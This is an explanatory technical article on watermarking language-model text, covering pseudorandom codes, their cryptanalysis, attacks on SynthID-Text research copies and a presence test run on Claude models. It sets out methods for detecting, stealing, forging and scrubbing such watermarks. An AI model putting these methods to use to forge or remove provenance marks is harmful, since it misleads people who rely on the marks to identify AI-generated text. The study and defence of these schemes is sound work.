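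Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that when a provider reuses the same list of random numbers, each response has the right distribution on its own, but all the responses lean the same way at the same position. Certain first words might then appear too often across the model's responses. To reduce this bias, a provider can store many lists and pick one at random for each response, or start at a random place in a single list, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did. The detector must then check every list or starting place.

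As the number of possible starting points grows, the observer's work increases more slowly than the detector's. With 256 starting points, someone who repeats one prompt has an even chance of seeing an exact duplicate after about 20 responses. With a million, this takes about 1,200 responses, while the detector has to try all million starting points. Christ and Gunn conclude that if the detector runs in a practical amount of time, an observer without the key can also notice the watermark in a practical amount of time.

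### Estimating the sequence

In *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, Reynolds, He and colleagues (2025) went beyond detecting the watermark and estimated both secrets of the inverse transform version, starting with the ordering. Their attacker writes prompts that leave the model with two equally likely tokens. At a given position, ξ is the same in every response, so the software always picks the token that comes earlier in the ordering if ξ is below 0.5, and always the later one otherwise. The attacker compares many pairs this way to sort the vocabulary.

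The attacker can't tell whether the resulting order is reversed, but this doesn't matter because either direction can reproduce the same choices. Reynolds and colleagues proved that reversing the order and replacing every ξ with 1 − ξ leaves the choices unchanged, and that no other pair of secrets does.

Once the order is known, each response limits ξ to an interval. In the weather example, the first response was "sunny", so ξ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. For a second prompt, the probabilities are 50% for "cold", 30% for "sunny" and 20% for "warm". The model again writes "sunny", which narrows the range to 0.5–0.8. For a third prompt, "cold" has a probability of 60% and the model writes "cold", so ξ lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

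If the prompts spread these boundaries fairly evenly, N responses shrink the interval roughly in proportion to 1/N, because every response gives a firm bound. An attacker estimating a red-green list has to average noisy counts, so the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Repeating one prompt adds nothing, since it produces the same token and the same interval.

A longer list slows the attack because there are more numbers to estimate. Random starting points also slow it. With 256 possible starting points and 50-token responses, 1,000 responses give about 195 observations of each number instead of 1,000, and the attacker first has to work out where each response started. The study's estimation procedure assumes that every response begins at the same place in the list, so it doesn't include this step.

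Reynolds and colleagues tested forgeries on four open models, with 100 texts of 50 tokens in each condition. A text passed if the detector gave it a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked text would match the list at least as well. Genuine marked text had a median p-value of 0.0001, and forgeries made with only half of the vocabulary order had the same median on every model. With a quarter of the order, the medians stayed below 0.001, but many individual forgeries failed.

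The study's setup favors the attacker. The interface returns the probabilities of the top tokens, which the attacker needs to compute the intervals, and a public detector returns exact p-values for checking the forgeries.

The number of queries the attack needs is also unclear. The paper gives it as tens of thousands in one place and fewer than 100 in another. Both figures are too low for sorting 50,000 tokens with one pairwise comparison per query, which takes at least 700,000 comparisons, and 100 comparisons aren't enough to sort even 30 tokens. So either the attack needs only a small part of the order, or each query settles many comparisons at once.

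The text quality results are also odd. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Marked text from Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 16, against 5 for its unmarked text. For the small model OPT-125M, the figures were 132 and 9. A distortion-free watermark shouldn't cause a gap like that. The unmarked texts probably came from more cautious sampling settings. The forgeries read about as well as genuine marked text, but the genuine marked text in this experiment was itself of low quality.

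The main result still holds because it follows from the design. Reading an unchanging list from the same starting point each time exposes the list. The Gumbel version is no safer in principle, and Reynolds and colleagues note that Pang and colleagues had already spoofed it using a public detector.

### Undetectability as a game

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a stronger guarantee in 2023, which they called undetectability. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, states it as a game. An observer without the key gets access to either the original model or the watermarked one. The observer may send any prompts, choose each one after reading earlier answers, and continue for as long as an efficient algorithm can run. Then the observer guesses which model it was. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient observer D,

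|Pr[D guesses "marked" with the marked model] − Pr[D guesses "marked" with the original]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter. The designer raises it to get more security, which usually requires longer keys and outputs. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The function negl(λ) is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of λ.

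Undetectability rules out learning the key from outputs. An attacker who could build a table that gives fresh marked text higher scores than unmarked text could win the game by spending half the queries on building the table and half on scoring new responses. If no efficient observer can win, no efficient attacker can build such a table, recover the key, or even test whether a watermark is present. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that an undetectable watermark is also distortion-free, but a distortion-free watermark is not necessarily undetectable. The paper classifies the schemes of Aaronson and of Kuditipudi and colleagues as detectable.

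The restriction to efficient observers is unavoidable. With unlimited computing time, an observer could try every key and see whether one of them fits.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir built a scheme that meets the definition by never reusing a context. The software writes without a watermark until the response contains so much randomness that no other response is likely to share its opening. It then uses that opening, together with the key, to choose the remaining words. If someone edits the opening, the detector can no longer recompute those choices.

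The definition of undetectability doesn't cover paraphrasing, theft of the key, or the insertion of a false sentence into a genuine marked passage. It also applies only to observers who can't query a detector. Cryptographers have defined a stronger property for those who can, and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses "ideal" codes, which stay secure even when an attacker can submit texts for decoding. Undetectability also doesn't limit what a legitimate holder of the detection key can do. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) worry that a key holder could scan a person's public posts to learn which topics that person uses AI for. They propose keys that work only on outputs about specified subjects.

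Making an image watermark undetectable doesn't make it hard to remove. An image generator starts from random noise, a list of thousands of numbers centred on zero, and gradually turns it into a picture. The watermarks discussed here hide one bit in the sign of each starting number. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, noticed that an attacker who works back from the picture to those numbers can flip the signs of the ones nearest zero with only a tiny change.

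To flip a fifth of the signs this way, the attacker has to move the starting point by about 13% of its length, compared with about 73% using random noise. Lee and colleagues found reductions of up to 15 times in some settings. They suggest rotating the list of numbers by a secret amount before reading the signs, so that the attacker can't see which signs are easy to flip.

### Pseudorandom codes, step by step

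To make a watermark that is undetectable and survives edits, Christ and Gunn proposed replacing the randomness a model uses with codewords from an error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundancy so that a receiver can still recognise a message after some of its bits have changed. Their codes, called pseudorandom codes, look like coin flips to anyone without the decoding key, unlike ordinary codes, which have an obvious structure.

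All arithmetic is on bits, with 1 + 1 = 0. The secret key contains a matrix P of 0s and 1s. Each row of P is a check that selects t positions in the codeword, whose bits must add up to 0. P is sparse because t is small. A second matrix, G, turns a short random string s into a long string that passes every check because PG = 0.

Here is a code with six positions and three checks. The checks cover positions 1, 2 and 4, then 2, 3 and 5, then 1, 3 and 6. G copies the three bits of s into the first three positions and fills in the others so that each check adds up to 0. The encoder also flips a few bits at random (the noise e) and adds a fixed random string z. With s = 101, the steps are:

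| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gs, which passes all three checks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e, which flips position 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z, the same for every codeword | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codeword Gs + e + z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The decoder adds z again, which cancels it and leaves 101100. The first check gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 0 and passes. The second gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and fails because of the flipped bit. The third passes. A random string would fail half of its checks on average, so one failure in three hints at a watermark. Without z, a string of zeros would pass every check.

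Three checks are too few to prove anything, but real codes have thousands. The image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song has 16,384 positions and, with t = 3, nearly 15,800 checks. When the detector reconstructs the starting noise from the picture, about 7.4% of the bits are wrong. Each three-position check then fails about 19% of the time, so roughly 3,000 fail in all. A random string fails about 7,900 checks, give or take 60. Under Christ and Gunn's rule, the decoder accepts any string that fails fewer than about 6,500.

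Longer checks are harder for an attacker to find, but each wrong bit affects more of them. At the same error rate, checks of 14 positions fail about 45% of the time, above the 41% threshold, so the decoder would miss genuine marks.

In an image, the codeword's bits set the signs of the starting numbers. In text, the software represents each token as a string of bits and uses the codeword to choose them. The codeword decides the next bit if the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, but it has almost no influence if the model gives one of them a 99% probability, and the detector will read about half of such bits wrongly. Using a fresh s for every response keeps the codewords from resembling each other, and the detector needs only one set of checks however many responses the provider releases.

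Two hardness assumptions support the claim that codewords look random. The first, learning parity with noise, holds that nobody can efficiently tell Gs + e from random bits, even knowing G. Without the noise e, this would be easy to do by solving linear equations, but the noise makes some of the equations false without revealing which. The second, planted XOR, holds that nobody can efficiently tell a random matrix from one in which small hidden sets of rows add up to zero. Those sets are the checks in P. Christ and Gunn proved that their codes are pseudorandom if both problems are hard for every polynomial-time algorithm. They also proved that the first assumption is enough on its own if the problem is hard even for algorithms that run for about 2^√m steps, where m is the number of bits in the short random string s.

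A provider can publish G and z, so that anyone can embed the watermark but only the holder of P can detect it. Spoofing is then trivial by design, which is partly why signature-based watermarks exist.

### What the cryptanalysts found

The proofs cover what happens as codes grow longer, but they don't specify how long a code has to be. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) were the first to work out how much computation attacks require at sizes people might use. All three of their attacks assume that the attacker has G.

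In partial key recovery, the attacker looks for a set of t rows of G that add up to zero. With 16,384 rows and t = 4, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ sets to try. Wang and colleagues split G in half, list the sums of pairs from each half, about 34 million per list, and look for a sum that appears in both. The attacker can shorten the lists further, because finding any few of the thousands of secret checks is enough. They recovered about nine checks on average on text from a small DeepSeek model, and about six on images. These checks are a tiny part of P, but an attacker with many outputs can apply them to every output.

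The weak-key attack exploits how the software generates keys. In the text scheme, 1% of G's rows are random and each of the others is the sum of t − 1 of these. With 2¹⁷ rows and t = 3, the software draws about 130,000 sums from only 860,000 possibilities, so many rows are duplicates. Two identical rows give two codeword positions that, before the noise, always agree or always differ, depending on z. Nearly every text key is weak when t is 3 or 4. At t = 5 the share is one in 15, and it falls quickly as t increases. From t = 5 upward, an attack on one particular provider will therefore usually fail because that provider's key isn't weak.

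Keeping G secret wouldn't make a weak key secure. With 7.4% of the bits wrong, a matching pair of positions keeps its relation in 86% of images, compared with 50% by chance. By that arithmetic, someone with about 100 marked images could compare all 134 million pairs of positions and identify the matching ones from the outputs alone.

The last attack removes the mark. The attacker works out which codeword bits the noise has already flipped, then flips only the correct ones. If 20% of the bits are already wrong, flipping another 20% at random leaves 32% wrong, because some flips undo old errors. An attacker who avoids the existing errors can reach 40%. Starting from recovered codewords, Wang and colleagues removed the mark from 67% of 100 images while changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and from 96% with a limit of 16.

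The table gives the computation required, in bits of security. The claimed level reflects the number of possible checks to search. The figures for text assume a code of 2¹⁷ bits, a generous upper limit for a response of 4,096 tokens.

| Scheme and check size | Claimed | Partial key recovery | Weak keys | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, t = 3 | 39 | 22 | 23 | 57 |
| Image, t = 5 | 63 | 34 | 40 | 51 |
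| Image, t = 7 | 86 | 45 | 56 | 49 |
| Text, t = 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| Text, t = 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| Text, t = 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

The headline figure of 2²² operations to detect a watermark applies to t = 3. An ordinary computer can do that many operations, about four million, in less than a second. For the image scheme, partial key recovery takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations for every t from 3 to 7.

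In practice, with t = 3, attackers identified 93% of marked images using a few recovered checks and 96% using the weak-key test, with no false alarms. Attackers who lacked the provider's image model did nearly as well with a closely related one. Gunn, Zhao and Song had earlier trained a neural network to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and it failed, but that evidently shows little about what someone who knows the algebra can find.

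The text scheme had a more basic problem, which was that its own detector couldn't find the watermark in 1,024-token responses at the normal sampling temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses. At 1.4, the detector found 60% of the watermarks, but the text kept switching between languages. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks at 1.8, where the output was close to unreadable, so the watermark they broke had no practical use.

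### Weak parameters and sound theorems

Wang and colleagues propose a repair for each attack. Increasing t and the code length n stops partial key recovery. To avoid weak keys, the software should choose P first and then compute G from it, which takes more time but makes duplicate rows very unlikely. The image scheme should also add more noise, since its encoder flips only 1.8% of the bits at t = 3, and drop a decoding step that recovers a hidden message, because that step works only if t stays small even as the code gets longer.

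Changing the parameters alone can't provide 128-bit security against all three attacks. Even with a code length of 2²⁴ bits, removal takes at most 2¹²² operations, so the code would have to be longer. Wang and colleagues assumed that a language model's longest response would be 32,768 tokens, which provides about 2²⁰ bits even if each token carries 32 bits. A response four times as long would provide 2²² bits. The starting noise of a large image provides 2¹⁶ bits.

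The requirement of more than 2²⁴ bits comes from the removal attack. For text, that attack seems the least worrying of the results, because an attacker has little reason to run 2⁷³ operations to remove a watermark when a paraphrasing model can rewrite the passage for a few cents. Partial recovery matters more for the secrecy of the key, and its requirement is lower. With t = 15, a code of about 2²⁰ bits would be enough, though that is still a book-length response.

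None of this refutes Christ and Gunn's theorem. They let t grow with the logarithm of the code length n, so the time needed for partial key recovery grows faster than any fixed power of n. An attack can be practical at n = 16,384 and still become infeasible as n increases. Only an error in the proof would overturn the theorem, though an efficient way to solve the underlying problems would make it useless. The theorem never covered the image scheme, because that scheme fixes t at 3, which lets an attacker try every possible check in time that grows only as n³.

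Wang and colleagues themselves expect adequate parameters to restore the protection that the two assumptions provide. Cryptographers still build on both assumptions. *Quantum Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) restates them for attackers with quantum computers, and the construction in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) can use any codes based on them as a component.

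In December 2025, Christ, Gunn and three co-authors also introduced a code without sparse checks. The encoder picks a random polynomial with k coefficients and evaluates it at n points. It then uses a secret key to shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols at each one. Finally, noise replaces some symbols at random. The code's security rests on a newer conjecture, which Liu and Sakzad tested at realistic sizes in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026).

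The test counts the positions at which two responses agree. Shuffling and relabelling both responses in the same way doesn't change that number. With k = 2 the polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so two different noise-free codewords agree in at most one place. Two random strings of 17 symbols from an alphabet of 16 agree in two or more places about 29% of the time. Marked responses therefore agree in two or more places less often than random strings would. Noise obscures this difference, and with larger k random strings exceed the codewords' limit less often, but the difference is still detectable with enough pairs of responses. On GPT-2, with codes of this length, 1,000 responses were enough to separate marked from unmarked output perfectly.

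Liu and Sakzad calculate that an observer needs between 2²⁹ and 2⁵⁸ responses of 300 words each, depending on the model and the amount of editing. The low end is about 540 million responses, which a large provider might release but an outsider would struggle to collect, and the observer would have to compare about 2⁵⁷ pairs. Reaching 2¹²⁸ takes responses of about 1,000 to 1,600 words for GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 for Llama 2 7B. The number of responses again grows faster than any fixed power of the code length, so the result does not refute the conjecture. The observer can only test whether the watermark is present, and the test does not recover any part of the key or help in forging a text.

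## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude: a published design with undisclosed keys

Google and Anthropic both mark their chatbots' text with versions of SynthID-Text, a distortion-free watermark with no proof of undetectability. Dathathri, See and colleagues published the design in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), so outsiders know the method but not the keys, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed several of the settings it uses for Claude.

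### Tournament sampling

To choose the next token, the software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and compares them in pairs over successive rounds. Each round has its own key. A function combines that key with the context and the candidate, and returns a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score advances, and the software breaks ties at random.

Three rounds need eight candidates, and the same word can appear more than once. Suppose that after "The weather today is" the software draws "sunny" and "cold" three times each, and "mild" and "grey" once each. For this context, the keys give these scores:

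| Word | Times drawn | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cold | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mild | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bracket then runs as follows:

| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny–cold, sunny–mild, cold–grey, cold–sunny | cold, mild, cold, cold |
| 2 | cold–mild, cold–cold | mild, cold |
| 3 | mild–cold | cold |

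The software writes "cold", whose three scores average 0.67. In another context the same keys would give the four words different scores, and the software might write "sunny" instead.

Dathathri and colleagues used 30 tournament rounds in most of their experiments. Running the full tournament would take about a billion candidates per token, so software can instead calculate its effect on the probabilities directly. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this made text generation 0.57% slower.

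The simplest detector recomputes the scores of every token in every round and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and marked text averages more because winners tend to have more 1s than losers. A text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores, so the standard deviation of its average is only about 0.0065. In research copies of the scheme on two small models, marked text averaged 0.57 and 0.58, more than ten standard deviations above 0.5 for a text of that length. More rounds don't always help the detector. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the plain average is vulnerable to added rounds, and they describe an attack that exploits this.

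The tournament is distortion-free if every match has exactly two competitors. Suppose "sunny" and "cold" are equally likely, and only "sunny" scores 1 in a round. "Sunny" wins unless both competitors are "cold", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If only "cold" scores 1, the probability of "sunny" falls to 25%. Random keys make these two cases equally likely, so the average stays at 50%. Matches with three or more competitors make the watermark stronger but distort the probabilities.

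Each later round starts from the probabilities left by the round before. If "sunny" alone scores 1 in a second round, its probability rises from 75% to 94%. Over 30 rounds, two words' scores differ about 15 times, and by then one word is usually almost certain to win. So an attacker who sees the same context and probabilities again will nearly always see the same word. By this arithmetic, SynthID-Text leaks about as much from a repeated context as Gumbel sampling does, and somewhat more than a red-green watermark with a bonus of 2.

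### Masking repeated contexts

SynthID-Text limits repetition with a rule called repeated-context masking. The software records each context it uses to place the watermark. If a context comes up again, the software draws the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities, without watermarking it.

If a long response contains "one of the most" five times and the context is four tokens long, only the word after the first occurrence carries the watermark. Masking the other four is meant to protect the text, since applying the same bias repeatedly can push a model into repeating itself. It also slows leakage, because an attacker gets one marked choice and four unmarked ones from that response instead of five marked ones.

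In most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, however, the software cleared the history after each response, so it would again mark the next response that contained "one of the most", using the same keys and scores. A thousand such responses give an attacker a thousand marked choices in one context, far more than the two-word example needs.

The published algorithm also allows a longer history, covering the last K responses. With an unlimited history, the software would mark each context only once, and no one could learn anything by counting repeated contexts. But common phrases would almost never carry the watermark, and the software would have to check each new context against all the ones it had already marked. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that stronger settings can make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation.

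### Use in Gemini and Claude

Google first tested the watermark on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a model that watermarked its responses and an equal number to one that didn't. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed between the two by 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google then began watermarking responses in Gemini. In October 2024 it made the tool open source, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported.

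Anthropic followed nearly two years later, first giving notice in a help article published on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirmed that the method is a version of SynthID-Text. It explains that a key and "a few words that come before" determine which word Claude picks. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe, where the law requires one.

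Marking began with models released after 2 August 2026 and has since spread to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older ones, it warns that outputs may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the sampling settings.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many words or tokens make up the context, how many keys it uses, whether it changes them, how it handles repeated contexts or when it leaves text unmarked. For Gemini, the published experiments used four-token contexts and 30 rounds, but the product may use different settings. For now, an attacker has to guess these details.

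Anthropic says that the mark contains nothing about the user. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that different customers' texts follow the same pattern, so an attacker could pool them.

### Attacks on research copies

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that SynthID-Text is vulnerable to stealing, spoofing and scrubbing. Researchers have since measured how vulnerable it is by adding it to small public models and attacking those models.

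In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an adaptive stealing attack, for which they collected 10,000 watermarked texts from each of two models, with 2.7 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker doesn't know which of the preceding tokens affect the watermark, so it builds eight tables of word counts, one for each way of using or ignoring the last three tokens. At every step, it picks the table that most favours words both likely in the watermarked texts and plausible in the text it is writing.

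This worked poorly for spoofing SynthID-Text. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, 4 to 13% of the forgeries passed as marked, compared with 36 to 48% for the red-green scheme. All of the genuine marked texts passed. The forgeries' average scores were 0.504 to 0.507, and a 200-token text needs about 0.515 to pass, so most forgeries had picked up some of the pattern but not enough to pass.

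Part of the reason is probably that SynthID-Text, like the Sum version of the red-green scheme, feeds the whole context into its keyed function at once, so partial matches reveal little. The attack also weakens when the watermark depends on tokens further back than the three the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of the red-green scheme that uses only one earlier token. They measured success by AUC, which is 1 if the detector always scores forgeries above unmarked text and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.89 when that token was three places before the new one and 0.61 when it was four places before.

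Scrubbing worked better. When the attacker used the stolen information to steer the paraphrasing model DIPPER, the detector's AUC on SynthID-Text fell to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. With DIPPER alone, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.76. But at the 1% setting, the detector already missed 81 to 93% of the texts paraphrased by DIPPER alone, so the stolen information could add little.

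A second approach is to train a model to imitate the marked one. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a smaller "student" model on about 10,000 marked outputs, and the student picked up some of the watermark along with the writing style. *DITTO* then compared the student's logits before and after this training. Averaging the differences over many contexts should mostly cancel those due to subject matter and leave the watermark's bias, both overall and after particular word sequences. The attacker multiplies this estimate by a chosen strength and adds the result to the logits of an unmarked model.

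The idea is older than *DITTO*, which presents itself as the first use of this inheritance for spoofing. *TANGO* (2026), a paper on watermarks for another type of language model, credits Gu and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a student can learn to write watermarked text. *DITTO* adds the step of extracting and strengthening the bias. On creative writing with SynthID-Text, training alone got 38 to 43% of texts past the detector, and the full method got 84 to 89%.

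The same method failed on book reports:

| Attack on SynthID-Text | Forgeries accepted | Unmarked texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *DITTO*, creative writing | 84–89% | 6–15% |
| *DITTO*, book reports | 6–13% | 7–9% |
| Adaptive stealing | 4–13% | 1% |

The unmarked texts in the first two rows came from the attacker's models before the attack. The detector was supposed to flag 1% of unmarked text but flagged 6 to 15% of theirs, so its threshold was too lenient for these models. This leniency can't explain the jump to 84% on creative writing, but on book reports the forgeries were flagged hardly more often than text without a forged mark. An and colleagues don't explain why the results differed between the two kinds of writing. They say the attack is sensitive to the models' size and architecture, and that they didn't determine where it stops working.

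### From small models to deployed ones

A commercial chatbot is harder to attack than these copies, partly because its model is usually larger and more advanced. Dathathri and colleagues note that such models tend to be more certain of the next word. The models' responses therefore carry less of the watermark and reveal less about it.

The attacker also needs to split text into tokens the way the target does. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the red-green scheme, 90 to 93% of forgeries passed when the attacker and the target used the same Llama model. When the attacker used Qwen, which has a different vocabulary, 47 to 48% passed. Anyone attacking Claude would have to infer how it splits text and guess the context length, which the researchers in these studies could choose. Few outsiders can run Claude's detector to check whether a forgery works.

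A popular chatbot produces far more than ten thousand texts every day. If the keys stay the same, an attacker can make up for a weak signal by collecting more texts.

### A presence test

An attacker may want to check whether a watermark is present before trying to steal it. Thibaud Gloaguen and three colleagues published tests for this in 2025. They detected SynthID-Text on models they had watermarked themselves, but found no watermarks in the commercial services they tested, none of which said it used one. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried one of the tests on Claude after Anthropic had said it was watermarking its newer models.

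The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence and adds a fruit. Ten openings ("I ate", "I chose" and so on) and nine digits make 90 combinations, and the tester tries each one several times.

If the context is four tokens long and each digit is one token, the watermark's scores for the fruits depend on the digits and not on the opening. If the keys give plums high scores after 3333, plums should be more common after 3333, and perhaps rarer after 7777, in all ten openings. An unmarked model may choose plums more often after "I picked" than after "I ate", but there is no obvious reason for its choice to change with the digit.

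The tester takes the model's favourite fruit and marks each combination in which it is unusually rare or unusually common for that opening. If Rⱼ and Gⱼ are the numbers of openings in which it is rare and common after digit j, the score is

S = max(max Rⱼ, max Gⱼ) − max(min Rⱼ, min Gⱼ).

It can reach 10, when one digit affects every opening and another affects none. To see what chance would produce, the tester shuffles the 90 results thousands of times and recalculates S each time.

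Desyatirikov first tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. S was 10 with SynthID-Text on and 1 with it off. The test succeeded in all 30 trials even with three answers per combination. However, it can miss weak watermarks. With only one tournament round, it succeeded in 13% of trials at 1,000 answers per combination, but with two rounds it succeeded every time at ten answers per combination.

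### Ten attempts without a detection

In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. The ten configurations differed in the number of digits, whether number words or nonsense words replaced the digits, which fruits were used, whether requests were sent singly or in batches, and whether Claude wrote a paragraph first. None detected a watermark. S was never above 2 in nine of them, and the other was uninformative because Claude chose pears in 612 of 628 answers.

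Repeated-context masking is a possible reason. In the published code, the history of used contexts is empty when a response begins. Desyatirikov changed one line so that the history also included every context in the user's prompt. Because the test makes the model copy a sentence from the prompt, the software then treated the digits as a repeat and didn't watermark the word that the test measures. On the small model, S fell from 9 to 1, the same as with no watermark, although everything the model composed itself was still watermarked. Collecting more answers can't fix this, because the measured word carries no signal.

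A provider might want that change anyway, because it avoids marking text that the model copied from a user. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way. The experiment shows that a failed presence test may be very weak evidence that a model is not watermarked.

Desyatirikov then tried to get the digits into Claude's answer without putting them in the prompt. One version asked for "twelve copies of the digit 3". It gave a false alarm on the unmarked Qwen model, which associated certain digits with certain fruits when the prompt named them. Another version asked for two lines, with either the same number in both or a different number in each, so that masking would affect only the repeated number. This worked on Qwen but gave a positive result on both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't marked at the time. Without an unmarked Claude model for comparison, the Fable result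 would have looked like evidence of a watermark. In fact, the difference in wording had changed the answers. Fable's first fruit was bananas 42% of the time when the prompt asked for the same number twice, and 13% of the time when it asked for two different numbers.

### The redesigned test

The final version shows Claude a 40-digit number with a space after every digit and asks for it without the spaces, so the unspaced number first appears in Claude's answer. Nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit, and the four words are plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Anthropic's token counts suggest that Claude groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves the 40th digit as a separate token.

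Desyatirikov fixed the analysis in advance. A detection required a p-value below 0.01 for Fable, a p-value above 0.05 for Haiku 4.5, and no clustering of refusals on particular digits. Desyatirikov later added Sonnet 5, which was also unmarked then, as a second control.

Fable's answers changed with the last digit. Kiwis made up 68% of its answers after a final 1 and 72% after a final 2, but 19 to 24% after a 3, 5 or 6. Desyatirikov adjusted for differences between openings, then measured the gap between the digits with the highest and lowest average share of the favourite word. The gap was 0.57 for Fable, 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5. On the planned score, the p-value was 0.0005 for Fable and 1 for both controls.

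But Fable's safety classifier had refused 44% of the requests, with between 78 and 177 refusals per final digit in the first round. Such uneven filtering could create a pattern by itself, so the result was inconclusive under the plan, and Desyatirikov reported it that way. The filter is an unlikely cause, though, because the combinations with few refusals showed nearly the same gap, 0.55.

Two further findings weaken the September result. The planned score depends on how one estimates the random variation, and the p-value was 0.055 with the formula in Gloaguen and colleagues' paper instead of the one in their code. Also, when Desyatirikov gave the same 40-digit task to Qwen3-8B with no watermark, the gap was 0.59. A model can evidently favor kiwis after certain digits without anyone intending it, so the size of Fable's gap alone doesn't show that Fable has a watermark.

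### The November re-test

The best evidence came from comparing the two controls, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, before and after Anthropic marked them. Anthropic's support page listed both as marked by 8 November 2026. Desyatirikov sent them the same prompts again, along with two newer models that had been marked from launch, and this time Claude refused none of the prompts.

| Model | Gap in September | Gap in November | Correlation of the November pattern with Fable's |
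|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.57 (marked) | not repeated | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 (unmarked) | 0.47 (marked) | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 (unmarked) | 0.13 (listed as marked) | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | 0.48 (marked) | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | – | 0.39 (marked) | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5's effect grew from almost nothing to nearly the size of Fable's, and the same final digits raised or lowered the share of kiwis. Neither a preference peculiar to Fable nor a refusal filter can explain that. The correlations are rough because they rest on only nine digits, and Sonnet 5's correlation was already 0.53 before marking. For limes, however, Sonnet 5's November pattern had a correlation of 0.97 with Fable's.

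Sonnet 5 was still inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because its p-value of 0.016 fell between the two thresholds. Sonnet 5.5 met the rule for detection, though the plan had classed it as exploratory. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation, and that seems right. The alternative is that Anthropic changed something else about Sonnet 5 between September and November that happened to give it Fable's preferences.

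Haiku 4.5 is an exception, with a planned score of 0 even though Anthropic listed it as marked. It copied the 40-digit number correctly in only 46% of its answers, which may have obscured the effect. Timing may also explain the score. An earlier, undated version of Anthropic's table, written before 10 November, has one tick for Haiku 4.5 where the current version has three. If that tick referred to signed files and not to text, Haiku 4.5 may have had no text watermark until shortly before the re-test, or even after it. However, Desyatirikov read the table on 8 November as listing a text watermark for the model.

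### How much a deployed watermark leaks

If the shift is the watermark, Anthropic's models seem to share keys that stayed in use for about two months, because the pattern in Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in November resembled the one in Fable in September. An attacker studying the watermark could then combine texts from several Claude models. The result would also rule out a fresh, independent key for every request, but not a small set of keys used in turn.

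That is still far from stealing the watermark. Desyatirikov used 4,965 answers from Fable to study nine artificial contexts, and didn't try to recover a key or to forge or remove a mark. To forge a mark in an email, someone would need to know which words Claude picks more often after thousands of ordinary phrases, not just that it picks kiwis more often after one particular 40-digit number. The attacks that try to learn these patterns, adaptive stealing and *DITTO*, have only been tested on models that the researchers marked themselves.

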